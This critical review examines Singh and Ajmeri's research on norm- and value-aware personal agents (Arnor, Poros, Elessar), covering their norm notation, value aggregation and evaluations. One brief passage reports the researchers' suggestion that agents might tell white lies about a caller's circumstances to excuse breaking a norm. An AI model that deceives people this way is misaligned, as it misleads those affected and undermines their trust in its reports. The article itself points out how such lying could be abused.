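# Munindar P. Singh and Nirav Ajmeri on agents that reason about norms and values

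## What the authors mean by norms, values and ethical action

Munindar P. Singh and Nirav Ajmeri are computer scientists who work on multiagent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that act for different people and interact with one another. Much of their joint research concerns small decisions that people hand over to software, such as whether a phone should ring during a meeting or who may see its owner's location. These decisions serve the owner but also affect other people. Singh and Ajmeri have proposed several designs for software that takes those people into account, chiefly Arnor (2017), Poros (2018) and Elessar (2020).

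Singh has taught at North Carolina State University since 1995. His *Curriculum Vitae* records that Ajmeri finished his doctorate under him in 2018 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until October 2020. Ajmeri then moved to England, where the University of Bristol lists him as Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence. The three recurring co-authors, Hui Guo, Sz-Ting Tzeng and Pradeep Murukannaiah (now at Delft University of Technology), also earned their doctorates under Singh. The work therefore comes largely from one research group and its alumni, who both built the systems and evaluated them.

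The group calls its programs socially intelligent personal agents, or SIPAs. In *Arnor*, Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with an agent that manages the ringer on Alice's phone. Alice is the primary stakeholder, the person the agent acts for. Her friend Bob calls while she is sitting with two coworkers, Charlie and Dave. These three are secondary stakeholders, who do not use Alice's agent but are affected by what it does. The group uses "social experience" to mean the collective experience the agent delivers to all four. The term is loose because the group changed how it measures social experience. For *Arnor*, the researchers measured how often agents complied with norms and how often they drew sanctions. In later simulations, they computed social experience as a score from numerical payoffs.

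### Writing down a norm

In this work, a norm is something one party may expect of another under stated conditions. The notation for norms comes from Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013). It grew out of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project that had to coordinate gliders, buoys and datasets belonging to many laboratories, none of which had authority over the others. Singh wrote the laboratories' expectations of one another in a form that a computer could check. Each norm names a subject (who owes), an object (who is owed), an antecedent (the condition that brings the norm into force) and a consequent (what the subject must do or avoid). The 2013 version also names the organisation within which the norm holds. The later papers on personal agents omit the organisation and use the form N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent).

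For a phone that may ring in a meeting, three norms look like this:

- Commitment: C(phone user, coworkers, place = meeting, ring = silent). In a meeting, the phone user owes the coworkers a silent phone.
- Prohibition: P(phone user, coworkers, place = meeting, ring = loud). In a meeting, the coworkers forbid the phone user a loud ring.
- Sanction: S(phone user, coworkers, place = meeting and ring = loud, feedback = scowl). If the phone rings loudly in a meeting, the coworkers scowl at its user.

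(The Arnor paper illustrates prohibition with an examination hall and prints "ring = silent" in the last slot. By the paper's own definition that would forbid silence; the forbidden act belongs there.)

The commitment and the prohibition require nearly the same behaviour, but a commitment ends once its subject has brought about the consequent, while the subject of the prohibition satisfies it only by reaching the end of the meeting without the forbidden ring. Singh's scheme has two further types, authorizations and powers, which play little part in the work on personal agents. In 2013, Singh used "sanction" only for punishments. The Arnor paper widens the term to cover positive, negative and neutral reactions, such as a smile or a scowl.

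Singh's notation gives a norm a direction by specifying who may complain to whom when someone breaks it. A rule such as "phones off in meetings" leaves this open, but in Singh's version the coworkers may complain to the phone user.

### Why an agent may break a norm

Software usually enforces rules by making violations impossible, as when a database refuses a reader without the right password. In *SoK*, a set of slides on governance, Singh calls this regimentation. He contrasts it with regulation, which discourages and corrects bad behaviour but still allows it. Norms belong to regulation, partly because nobody can regiment everything. For example, a researcher who has borrowed an ocean instrument has physical control of it, so no server can stop her from changing its firmware.

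Sometimes it is right to break a norm. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher has agreed not to publish alone, but she discovers a severe algae bloom hidden below the surface of a bay and reports it to the press. The sanctioning process absolves her because the violation protected public health. In a version of the phone example, Bob has been in a car accident and calls Alice for help during her meeting. His agent tells hers that the call is urgent, her phone rings loudly, and her agent explains the situation to Charlie and Dave, who, Ajmeri and colleagues write, would "presumably" not frown at her.

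Besides sparing Alice a scowl, that explanation may teach Charlie and Dave that the norm in force was closer to "silent in meetings unless someone needs urgent help" than to "silent in meetings". Ajmeri argues in his dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, that a deviation is often a sign of another norm that fits the context better. Poros builds on this observation. But an explanation also reveals information. In *From Machine Ethics to Internet Ethics*, Murukannaiah and Singh (2020) imagine a phone ringing in a library and ask, without answering, whether the app may compromise its user's privacy to save his reputation.

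Ajmeri and Singh treat privacy as something closer to manners, whereas much computer science treats it as a matter of keeping data secret, by encryption or by consent forms. A loud ring in a meeting intrudes on people who could reasonably expect to be left alone, and it exposes Alice to disapproval. If she answers, everyone in the room learns something about her and Bob. These harms depend on more than the data, since the same ring in Alice's kitchen harms nobody. The group draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context. If she is right, an agent cannot protect privacy with a fixed setting, because it has to take into account where it is, who is present and what those people expect.

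### From keeping norms to acting ethically

An agent that knew and followed all the norms would still fall short of what the group wants. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue this most fully in *Elessar*, where they use it to motivate a simulation of location sharing. They say that an action that complies with social norms is legitimate but may not be just, so norm compliance is "a weak standard for ethicality". For example, an office might have a norm that lets only managers' phones ring, and a phone that followed it would act legitimately but unfairly. Norms can also conflict, as Alice's do when she owes Bob an answer and her coworkers silence, and then compliance cannot determine what an agent should do.

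On this view, compliance leaves out concern for people other than the user. Ajmeri and colleagues assume that ethics inherently means looking beyond self-interest, so an agent that serves only its owner is not acting ethically, however politely it behaves. Even an agent that considers others is not a moral being. Murukannaiah and Singh insist that a machine acts on behalf of a human and that the two form a "duo", with the human accountable for what the duo does. They point out that if your agent sends your money to a swindler, you lose the money.

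To show concern for other people, an agent needs to know what matters to them, which the group describes in terms of values. A value is a broad motive that people across societies share but rank differently. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed ten, including security, achievement, conformity and self-direction. The group adapts such lists to the application, deriving privacy from self-direction and safety from security. *Designing Ethical Personal Agents* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a teenager who ranks privacy above safety and parents who do the opposite, when sharing the teenager's location affects all of them. One person's ranking can also change with the situation. A visually impaired man may want his agent to send friends pictures of his surroundings when he travels alone, but see no reason to give up that privacy when a trusted friend is with him.

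Once the agent has everyone's values, it must combine them, and the group changed its method for doing this. In the 2018 article, the agent follows the utilitarian rule, adding up the weighted gains of all stakeholders and taking the action with the largest sum. The Elessar paper objects that a large sum can hide bad treatment of a few people. It instead uses maximin, a rule it takes from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the agent chooses the action whose worst outcome for anyone is as good as possible.

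The rules can lead to very different results, as a small example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose Alice and Charlie are hiking at night and Alice's phone can share their location. Alice enjoys publicity, while Charlie dislikes it but is a little safer if a few friends know where the two of them are.

| Option | Alice | Charlie | Total | Worst outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 9 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 12 |
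| Share with close friends | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Share with no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the total means publishing the location to everyone, to Charlie's detriment. Maximin means sharing it with close friends. Minimising the gap between the two people means sharing it with no one, which leaves both worse off than sharing it with friends. The group uses "egalitarian" for maximin in one 2020 paper and for minimising disparity in another, though these are different aims.

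A well-known drawback of maximin is that it doesn't account for how much the better-off person loses. It would still rule out sharing with everyone if that were worth 900 to Alice instead of 9. Rawls also proposed his principles for the basic institutions of a society. The group itself extends them to a single decision by a phone, and the Elessar paper gives little separate argument for doing so. Both maximin and the total also require Alice's and Charlie's numbers to be on the same scale.

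Ajmeri and colleagues concede that unethical agents may exploit agents designed to be considerate, and call this partly an unavoidable consequence of ethics. They suggest that sanctions, or some artificial counterpart of guilt, might limit the damage.

### Two research agendas

Singh, Ajmeri and their co-authors published two papers, in 2020 and 2026, on where they think this line of work should go. Both appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of the main conference on multiagent systems. They contain arguments and lists of open problems but no experiments.

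Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, criticise research on AI ethics for looking at one machine at a time, such as a car that must choose whom to hit or an algorithm that makes biased predictions. They propose studying the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people and organisations together with the agents and data they use. This includes people whom a single-agent view tends to leave out. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician make decisions within the system, while the patient generally makes none but still has a stake in how it works.

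It also allows separate ethical judgements of the agent and the system. An agent's individual "posture" is how it responds to the values of those it affects. The system has its own posture, such as maximising total welfare or minimising disparity, which may differ from the agent's. The paper then poses six questions, about how to represent such systems, how agents should decide within them, how to verify a design formally, how to simulate it, how agents can learn people's values, and how stakeholders can negotiate the rules. Designers might verify, for example, whether a ringer agent always puts safety above privacy.

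Two of the paper's remarks are in tension with the group's own practice. Murukannaiah and colleagues write that value preferences cannot in general be treated as expected utilities, the numbers used in game theory, but the Elessar paper, published at the same conference, converts preferences into numerical utilities to combine them. Murukannaiah and colleagues also hold that asking people directly which values they prefer is likely to be futile, because answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do. They say agents should instead learn by watching real decisions and the reactions to them. Yet Elessar's simulated societies draw on a survey in which students imagined themselves in various situations.

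In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, which came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when norms and values diverge. They describe values as motivating people from within and norms as influencing them from outside, through laws, contracts, guidelines and the expectations of others. A system is in equilibrium when the two align, so that people can follow the norms and their own values with the same action. In their view, near-equilibrium may be enough, and some disobedience may even be desirable.

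Their examples of misalignment come mostly from the pandemic: a person who gets vaccinated against his religious principles, a strict mask norm that most passengers ignore, and a vaccination requirement that stays in force after the emergency ends. There are two ways to correct such misalignment. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms. In value reflection, a person reorders his values, comes to hold one of them more or less strongly, or discovers a preference he was unaware of. The authors want both. An organisation that only revised its norms would keep changing them to meet its members' passing demands. If its members never reconsidered their values, it would need ever more rigid or complicated norms.

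The authors also suggest that there are two tipping points. At one, a shift in values forces a revision of norms, for instance when people stop following an organisation's rules because they have lost confidence that it can protect their security. At the other, a norm becomes so well established that it permanently changes what people care about. Nobody has yet worked out where either tipping point lies, and the authors propose using game-theoretic models and simulations to look for them.

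A more basic difficulty is that existing measures mostly track compliance or the cost of enforcement. Ajmeri and colleagues admit that the field lacks metrics to distinguish people who comply because they have internalised a norm from people who comply because they fear sanctions. Masked passengers on a train behave the same in either case until the fines stop. The gap also undercuts the second half of the tipping-point idea, since a norm that changes values is one that people have internalised, and without such a metric nobody could tell whether a society had internalised it.

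Singh and Ajmeri openly describe value reflection as influencing the values of a system's members, and they call for agents with modules that start the process when values and norms repeatedly conflict. They say this should happen under human control and without undermining autonomy or pluralism, but they offer no mechanism to guarantee it. Equilibrium by itself does not ensure justice either, because people can come to value an unfair norm, and their society would then count as aligned.

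## A developer experiment and a simulation of phone-ringer agents

Ajmeri and Singh first tried out their ideas on agents that control a phone's ringer, for example during a meeting. In 2017 they and their colleagues had students program ringer agents with Arnor, a method for designing software that takes norms into account. A year later they simulated societies of up to 1,000 ringer agents to study Poros, a design in which an agent that breaks a norm gives its reasons. The first study provides some evidence about programmers, but neither provides evidence about phone users or the people near them.

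### Designing a ringer with Arnor

Arnor is a procedure for a human developer, who works through four steps.

1. **Goals.** The developer lists everyone the agent affects, what they want and what the agent could do about it. Alice wants to be reachable, to let callers know when she is not, to work without interruption and to avoid annoying people nearby. Her agent can set the phone to loud, vibrate or silent.
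2. **Context.** The developer works out when these goals clash. Being reachable conflicts with leaving others in peace when Alice is in a meeting or a theatre, so the agent needs to know where she is, who is with her, who is calling and how urgent the call is.
3. **Social expectations.** The developer writes down the norms and sanctions. Where two norms conflict, as Alice's commitments to Bob and to her coworkers do during a meeting, the developer records which of them wins in that context.
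4. **Social experience.** The developer considers how people will react over time and makes the agent favour actions that serve them well. If Alice takes every call in meetings, for example, her coworkers may stop inviting her.

The last step is the vaguest. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents could weigh arguments from consequences or popular opinion, but they give no formula for choosing an action.

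They compared Arnor with Xipho, an earlier method from the same group. *Xipho* (Murukannaiah and Singh, 2014) also used a phone ringer as its worked example. A developer using Xipho identifies which facts about the user's situation should settle each decision, then writes rules such as "if the surroundings are noisy, set the phone to loud". Xipho models callers and neighbours mainly as sources of information for the phone's owner, and it has no norms or sanctions. It is a fairly demanding baseline because it already handles context, so the comparison tests what Arnor's social steps add.

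### What the students built

Thirty students on a graduate computer science course took part over six weeks and earned points towards their grades. The researchers surveyed their skills, divided them into two groups of similar ability and gave each group its own message board to keep the groups from sharing their methods. After a practice phase, which did not count, every student modelled and programmed a ringer that had to adapt to the reactions of callers and neighbours. The students logged their hours after each session and rated its difficulty from 1 to 7. "Effort" in the results is hours multiplied by difficulty.

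| Measure | Arnor | Xipho |
|---|---|---|
| Mean development time | 13.27 hours | 17.72 hours |
| Mean effort | 61.54 | 96.6 |
| Quality of the models | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Adaptability coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Adaptability correctness | 100% | 95% |
| Norm compliance in simulation | similar | similar |

The Arnor group spent a quarter less time than the Xipho group and reported about a third less effort. These findings overlap because the effort score includes the hours spent. Dividing effort by time gives an average difficulty of roughly 4.6 for Arnor and 5.5 for Xipho, so both groups found the work fairly hard, though the Arnor group found it somewhat easier. The Arnor students don't seem to have saved time by producing worse models, which counts in Arnor's favour.

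But Ajmeri and colleagues give no significance test for time, difficulty or effort, and neither does Ajmeri's dissertation, which repeats the results. With thirty programmers of varying ability, a few slow ones could account for much of the gap of four and a half hours. In an earlier study from the same group, 46 students compared Xipho with its predecessor, Tropos, and Murukannaiah and Singh reported p-values of 0.046 for modelling time and 0.01 for effort. Without similar figures for Arnor, the time saving is suggestive at best.

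The difference in correctness is also smaller than it looks. Coverage is the share of all required adaptive behaviours that a student got working, while correctness is the share of *attempted* behaviours that worked. If both groups got 80% of the requirements working, the Xipho group delivered as much as the Arnor group but also attempted slightly more behaviours that failed.

The researchers then ran the students' agents through simulated calls during a meeting. In one scenario, the norm of silence stayed fixed. In the other three, the norm expired, most participants left the room, or the coworkers became more tolerant of ringing. Arnor agents drew fewer sanctions than Xipho agents in the first three scenarios. In the fourth, they adapted a little more slowly and drew slightly more. Ajmeri and colleagues don't explain why agents with similar rates of compliance drew different numbers of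 sanctions. Perhaps callers also sanctioned the agents, so an agent could keep the phone silent during the meeting and still annoy the person phoning.

In their closing summary, Ajmeri and colleagues write that Arnor produces agents "of higher quality", but the only measure they call quality is model quality, on which the groups did not differ significantly. They list correctness and sanctions as separate benefits. In *Engineering Socially Intelligent Personal Agents via Norms*, a two-page account of his thesis, Ajmeri (2017) reports the null result and doesn't claim higher quality. In the Arnor paper's abstract, Ajmeri and colleagues also promise a better social experience "to end users", though the study had no end users and the coworkers who issued the sanctions were simulated. They acknowledge that they tested a single application and that the agents mostly reflected the privacy attitudes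 of the students who wrote them.

### How a Poros agent excuses itself

With Arnor, a developer decides in advance which norm should win. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, wanted agents to learn this from one another. Suppose Alice's father calls her urgently while she is in a meeting with Charlie. One norm tells her to answer her family and another tells her to ignore calls in meetings. With Poros, the call proceeds as follows:

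1. Alice's agent consults its history of earlier calls and predicts which response will give the people involved the best experience. It uses linear regression for the prediction, and once in a while it picks a response at random.
2. The phone rings, which breaks the meeting norm. The agent reveals to Charlie's agent that the caller is family and the call is urgent. It also reveals to the father's agent where Alice is and how she is related to the people around her.
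3. Charlie's agent works out what it would have done with the same call in the same place. If it would have rung too, it treats the ring as compliant. Otherwise it sanctions Alice's agent.
4. Alice's agent adds the call to its history, including the context, its choice, the norms that applied and the sanctions it received.

Each agent keeps its own history, so there is no central rulebook. Agents gradually learn the exceptions to a norm, as when they ring for urgent calls and others approve. The sanctions carry more information than a scowl would because each one responds to particular circumstances.

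To test this, the researchers simulated 250 or 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps. The agents moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, staying about 60 steps in each place. Each agent had circles of family, friends and coworkers, which averaged 50 members in the "dense" networks and 10 in the "sparse" ones. All agents began with the same norms, which were to answer calls at home, at parties and in the emergency room, to ignore calls in libraries and meetings, and to answer everyone except strangers calling casually. These norms often conflict, because almost every call an agent receives in a library or a meeting comes from someone the agent is supposed to answer.

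The simulation compared Poros agents with two other kinds. Fixed agents kept to the initial norms and chose at random when the norms conflicted. Sanctioning agents learned from their histories, as Poros agents did, but they revealed nothing and judged others by the initial norms. The researchers measured social experience, computed from the payoffs to everyone involved in a call, and social cohesion, the proportion of agents that perceived an action as complying with the norms. The table gives the range across the four networks, in a society whose agents weighted everyone equally.

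| Agents | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.53–0.56 | 52–53% |
| Sanctioning | 1.11–1.22 | 61–64% |
| Poros | 2.14–2.19 | 82–83% |

For the first 1,000 steps, all three kinds of agent scored the same. Their scores then diverged as the learning agents began to use their histories, and Poros ended with the highest score in every network, with p-values below 0.01.

Ajmeri and colleagues also tried societies with other attitudes. Selfish agents, which gave their own payoffs a very large weight, did almost as well as the even-handed ones, with Poros scoring 2.13 and reaching 82% cohesion. Considerate agents, which weighted their neighbours above themselves, did badly, with social experience of −0.14 for Poros and −0.33 for Sanctioning, and cohesion of 48% and 41%. The researchers attribute this to agents ignoring calls they should have answered, out of concern for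 the people nearby.

Poros still beat Sanctioning among considerate agents, which is what the authors mean when they call their findings robust. But its 48% cohesion was lower than the 52% that Fixed agents achieved by tossing coins in the same type of network. The selfish agents did well because they answered nearly every call, which usually pleases both the caller and the owner. With these payoffs, an agent that ignores a call to avoid disturbing the neighbours can easily harm its owner and the caller more than it helps the neighbours.

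### Where the higher scores come from

The size of Poros's lead depends on how the researchers scored the neighbours. For the baseline agents, a neighbour's payoff depends on the place and on whether the phone's owner answers, so a call answered in a meeting always gives the neighbour −1. For Poros agents, the researchers used a different payoff table, based on whether the owner did what the neighbour would have done. Under that table, a call answered in a meeting gives the neighbour +1 if the neighbour would have answered too.

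The urgent call from Alice's father, with Charlie as the only neighbour, works out like this:

| What happens | Alice | Father | Charlie | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice answers; Charlie ignores the context | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice answers; Charlie accepts the reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alice ignores the call; Charlie ignores the context | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Alice ignores the call; Charlie would have answered | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |

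The first two rows describe the same ring, in the same room, heard by the same people. One scores 1 and the other 3. (The paper describes social experience as an average, but no single payoff is higher than 1, so scores such as 2.19 cannot be averages of these payoffs. Sums fit the reported range.)

A rough calculation shows that a sizeable lead can appear without any phone behaving differently. Suppose that calls come only from people Alice knows, that half are urgent, that she is equally often in each of the five places, and that there is always one neighbour. Under the baseline table, her best policy is to ignore casual calls in libraries and meetings and answer everything else, which earns an average of about 1.47 per call. If her neighbours agree with all of those choices, the same behaviour earns about 2.07 under the Poros table. The actual mix of calls in the simulation was surely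 different, so these figures can't show how much of the reported lead came from the tables and how much from the phones' behaviour.

The p-values account for random variation in the simulation but not for the choice of table. A cleaner test would have scored the calls of all three kinds of agent with both tables, but Ajmeri and colleagues report no such comparison. Cohesion has a similar problem. Sanctioning agents judge one another by the initial norms, while Poros agents judge with knowledge of the context, so the two percentages partly reflect different ways of judging.

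The authors do have a case for changing the table. They argue that people respond to reasons, and that earlier simulations missed this by treating every deviation as an offence. For example, a man who hesitantly takes a call from his heavily pregnant wife during a lab meeting will probably get kind remarks instead of scowls. On this view, Charlie is better off once he knows the reason, because much of what bothers people about a ringing phone is the apparent rudeness, and leaving his payoff at −1 would be inaccurate.

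This seems right about the direction of the effect, but may not be right about its size. The Poros table gives Charlie the same payoff for an interruption he approves of as for a silence he approves of, as if a good reason removed all the annoyance of being disturbed. If a good reason only brought his payoff back to zero, the call would score 2 instead of 3. Ajmeri and colleagues cite no measurements of how much an explanation soothes the people who hear it, and their simulation could not measure this because they chose the size of the effect themselves when they set the payoffs.

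The table also rewards agreement whatever the agents agree on. When a friend makes a casual call during a meeting, the payoffs sum to 2 if Alice answers and Charlie would have answered too, but to 0.5 if both think phones should stay silent. A society of Poros agents therefore scores higher by tolerating every call than by agreeing to keep meetings quiet. The paper doesn't list the norms the agents ended up with, so high cohesion might mean that they learned sensible exceptions for emergencies or that they came to tolerate every call.

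Giving reasons also reduces privacy, and neither table includes that loss. Poros agents always reveal their context, so everyone in the meeting learns who is calling Alice and whether the call is urgent, and the caller learns where she is and what kind of company she is in. This simplification is awkward in a paper whose subtitle describes its agents as "for Enhancing Privacy". The authors acknowledge it as a threat to privacy and say an agent should ideally weigh the privacy it would lose by explaining against the sanctions it would face for keeping quiet. They left that reasoning to later work, and the group's later Exanna agents disclose their reasons selectively.

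They also suggest that agents might tell white lies. Bob's agent could say that his son is in hospital when he is actually in drug rehabilitation, which would protect the family and still excuse the call. But Poros depends on neighbours judging the context they receive, and the simulated agents always report it truthfully. An agent that is free to lie about a diagnosis could also lie about urgency to excuse any call.

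## Elessar: a simulation built on a survey of privacy choices

Poros agents learn when they have a good reason to break a norm. Elessar agents instead decide what to do when the people they affect care about different things. Ajmeri and colleagues tested this on location sharing, because a user who shares his location also reveals where his companions are. They borrowed an engineering formula to balance everyone's preferences and tried it in a simulated society whose members copied the privacy choices of 58 students. Elessar agents gave the worst-off person in a typical encounter a better outcome than three simpler kinds of agent did. The researchers also conclude that Elessar agents "act ethically", but that conclusion depends on a link to Rawls's maximin rule that is weaker than they suggest.

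### Frank and Harold in Times Square

Gimli is an imaginary app that decides who may see its user's location. Its user, Frank, is a student who gets pleasure and recognition from sharing where he is. He has committed to telling his mother, Grace, where he is when he is away from home. When he travels to a mathematics olympiad at Yale, Gimli can share his location publicly, which keeps the commitment and earns him recognition but somewhat reduces his privacy and security.

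In Times Square, Frank meets his uncle Harold, who values privacy and has prohibited Frank from sharing his location publicly. Gimli now tells only Grace that the two are together. (In an earlier version of the story, in Ajmeri's dissertation, they meet in a Chicago pizzeria and Harold works for the National Security Agency.)

Frank's commitment and Harold's prohibition rule out telling everyone and telling no one. Gimli still has to choose between telling only Grace and telling a wider circle of friends, by weighing Frank's enjoyment against Harold's privacy.

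### How Elessar chooses

Elessar does the weighing with VIKOR, a method that Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, describe for choosing between engineering designs that do well on different criteria. In Elessar, each criterion is one value of one person, such as Harold's privacy. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each option a utility for every criterion, taking into account whether the option complies with the norms and what sanctions might follow. Each criterion also has a weight *w*, which shows how much the person cares about it.
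2. It works out the weighted regret for each criterion, which is *w* × (best − actual) / (best − worst). "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest utilities that any option offers on that criterion. If all options are equally good, the regret is zero.
3. It adds up an option's regrets to get *S*, the total regret.
4. It takes the largest of those regrets as *R*.
5. It rescales *S* and *R* to run from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and blends them: *Q* = *k* × (*S* − *S*min) / (*S*max − *S*min) + (1 − *k*) × (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min). With *k* = 1 only the total counts, and with *k* = 0 only the largest regret counts.
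6. It chooses the option with the lowest *Q* if that option beats the runner-up by a threshold *h*, or if it also has the lowest *S* and *R*. Otherwise it may choose any option whose *Q* is within *h* of the lowest.

For Times Square, the researchers gave Harold's privacy a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and everything else a weight of 1. They set *k* to 0.5. The regrets come out like this:

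| Option | Frank's regrets | Harold's regrets | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with all | security 0.5 | privacy 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Share with common friends | pleasure 1, recognition 1 | privacy 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Share with Grace only | pleasure 2, recognition 2, security 1 | none | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone produces the least total regret because it suits Frank so well. Telling only Grace avoids the largest single regret, Harold's loss of privacy, and has the lowest *Q*. Its *Q* is *k*/3 and the *Q* of telling everyone is 1 − *k*, so its *Q* remains lower for any *k* below 0.75.

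These numbers barely reflect the norms. Harold forbade only public sharing, but his loss of privacy is the same whether Frank tells their common friends or everyone. The calculation also omits Grace, even though Frank's commitment is to her.

The result is more sensitive to Harold's weight than to *k*. At *k* = 0.5, telling only Grace is the single best choice only if Harold's privacy has a weight above 3. Between 2 and 3 it ties with telling everyone, and below 2 Gimli tells everyone. If Harold's true weight were 2.5, he could therefore ensure that Gimli tells only Grace by claiming a weight of 4.

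Ajmeri and colleagues worry that unethical agents will exploit ethical ones, and here an ordinary user could exploit them just by exaggerating. They propose that users set their weights by rating values on a fixed scale, which limits how far Harold can exaggerate but doesn't penalize him for it. Ajmeri's dissertation mentions an alternative in which each person has a fixed number of points to distribute. Even then, Harold could put all his points on privacy without losing anything, since every option serves his other three values equally well.

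An auction could discourage exaggeration. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) describe a scheme by Squicciarini and colleagues in which users bid for the privacy setting they want on a shared item. It uses a Clarke tax, which charges bidders whose bids change the outcome. But Ulusoy and Yolum point out that the other users can band together and repeatedly override one person's privacy.

The choice also depends on the threshold *h*, for which the Elessar paper gives no value. Opricovic and Tzeng set it at 1 divided by one less than the number of options, which is 0.5 for three options. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33 and doesn't have the lowest *S*, so with that threshold Gimli could still tell everyone. Harold would need a weight of at least 4.5 to rule this out. When several options are acceptable, human decision makers using the original method can negotiate from them, while an Elessar agent picks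 one.

An option that nobody would choose can still affect the result. Sharing with common friends is the worst option in Times Square, with the highest *Q*, but if Gimli didn't offer it, the other two would tie at 0.5. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding or removing an option can change a VIKOR ranking, and compare the process to a competition. That may be acceptable when officials are comparing a fixed list of designs, but it is stranger in an app, where Harold's privacy could depend on how many choices the designer put in the menu.

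### From 58 students to 580 agents

Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) first presented the idea in a one-page poster, *Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*. They conjectured that an agent that understood people's values could give all of them a pleasant experience. To test this, they needed a society of people with preferences.

The researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, from a computer science course. The students first answered questions about how comfortable they were with sharing personal information online and whether sharing it had harmed them or might. They were then sorted by their answers into "cautious", "conscientious" and "casual" groups. Here "conscientious" means deciding case by case.

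Next, the students chose who should see a person's location in eight situations:

- attending a graduation ceremony
- presenting a conference paper
- studying in a library
- visiting an airport
- hiking at night
- being stuck in a hurricane
- going to a bar with a fake ID
- going to a drug rehabilitation centre

For each situation, respondents considered being alone or with a coworker, a friend, a family member or a crowd, which makes 40 combinations. They could share with everyone, common friends, companions or no one. They then chose again, with information about which values each choice would promote or harm.

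Ajmeri and colleagues describe the survey as immersive and say this reduces the risk that people's answers differ from how they would feel in real life. But the questionnaire in Ajmeri's dissertation asked the students to imagine being Aron, a graduate student building an app to recommend privacy settings, and to guess when a combination seemed unrealistic. Some of the choices are therefore guesses about what a fictional person would want, for instance when visiting a rehabilitation centre with a colleague.

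The students chose policies, and the researchers then set utilities to reflect those preferences. For one respondent, sharing a graduation with everyone is worth 1 for pleasure and 1 for recognition, while hiding a visit to a bar is worth 2 for privacy. No student reported that hiding the bar visit mattered twice as much as hiding a conference. A person gets the full utility when the agent chooses their preferred policy, and less the further the agent departs from it.

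The simulated society had 580 agents, ten for each student. They belonged to a small-world network, in which most links are within close-knit groups and a few connect distant ones. At each step, every agent moved at random to another of the eight places and chose a sharing policy for its user and any companions. The researchers ran the simulation three times for 2,000 steps. The agents visited all the places equally often, so hurricanes were as common as trips to the library, and the results give a lot of weight to unusual situations.

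The researchers compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. A user-only agent follows its own user's preference, which they say is how location sharing on social networks works today. A most-restrictive agent chooses the most private policy that anyone present prefers. A majority agent chooses the policy preferred by the most people present.

### What the simulation found

The results below are for a society with the same mix of attitudes as the students. The researchers measured each person's experience as a weighted sum of utilities. The best and worst figures are for the best-off and worst-off person in an average interaction. "Fairness" is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off people over 100 steps, so a higher number means a smaller gap.

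| Strategy | Mean | Best | Worst | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| User-only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most-restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's clearest advantage is in the worst experience, where the loss is half that of the next-best strategy. Its mean experience is only about 2% better than that of majority choice. The researchers predicted that Elessar would give the best-off person the best experience, but majority choice did slightly better. The fairness scores add little, because the best-off people do about equally well under every strategy, so the gap between them and the worst-off depends almost entirely on how the worst-off do.

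The most restrictive strategy produced the worst outcomes because telling hardly anyone disappoints people who wanted to share. Someone stuck in a hurricane, for example, may want others to know where they are. Under this scoring, maximum privacy is a poor default even in a society of mostly cautious people, where the worst experience under that strategy fell to −1.793.

The researchers also simulated three societies in which most people were cautious, conscientious and casual respectively. Elessar had the best worst-case result and the highest fairness score in all three. In the casual society, majority choice had a slightly higher mean than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383) but a worse worst-case experience (−0.921 against −0.667). Elessar's designers wanted this kind of trade-off, in which a small loss of average benefit protects the people who are worst off.

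Ajmeri's dissertation reports an earlier run, in which the system has the name Yumbo. It used the same survey and the same number of agents but different utilities. Yumbo also had the best worst-case result in all four societies, so that finding survived a change in the numbers. The ranking by mean was less stable. In the earlier run, majority choice came out ahead in the cautious society instead of the casual one. (The discussion at the end of the Elessar paper still names the cautious society, contrary to the paper's own results.)

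Ajmeri and colleagues ran the extra societies partly because their students might not represent the wider population. Changing the proportions shows that Elessar doesn't depend on one mix of attitudes. But all the societies contain copies of the same 58 students, so they can't show how Elessar would treat people missing from the survey, such as a worried parent or someone hiding from a stalker. Ajmeri's doctoral defence slides, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics and Privacy-Aware Social Computing* (2018), also list the small sets of situations and actions as limitations.

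### Do the agents act ethically?

Ajmeri and colleagues conclude that the agents act ethically because they treat each companion fairly, in the sense of Rawls's maximin rule. But VIKOR finds the largest regret for any single *value*, not for any person, so someone who loses moderately on several values can be worse off than anyone else without affecting *R* much.

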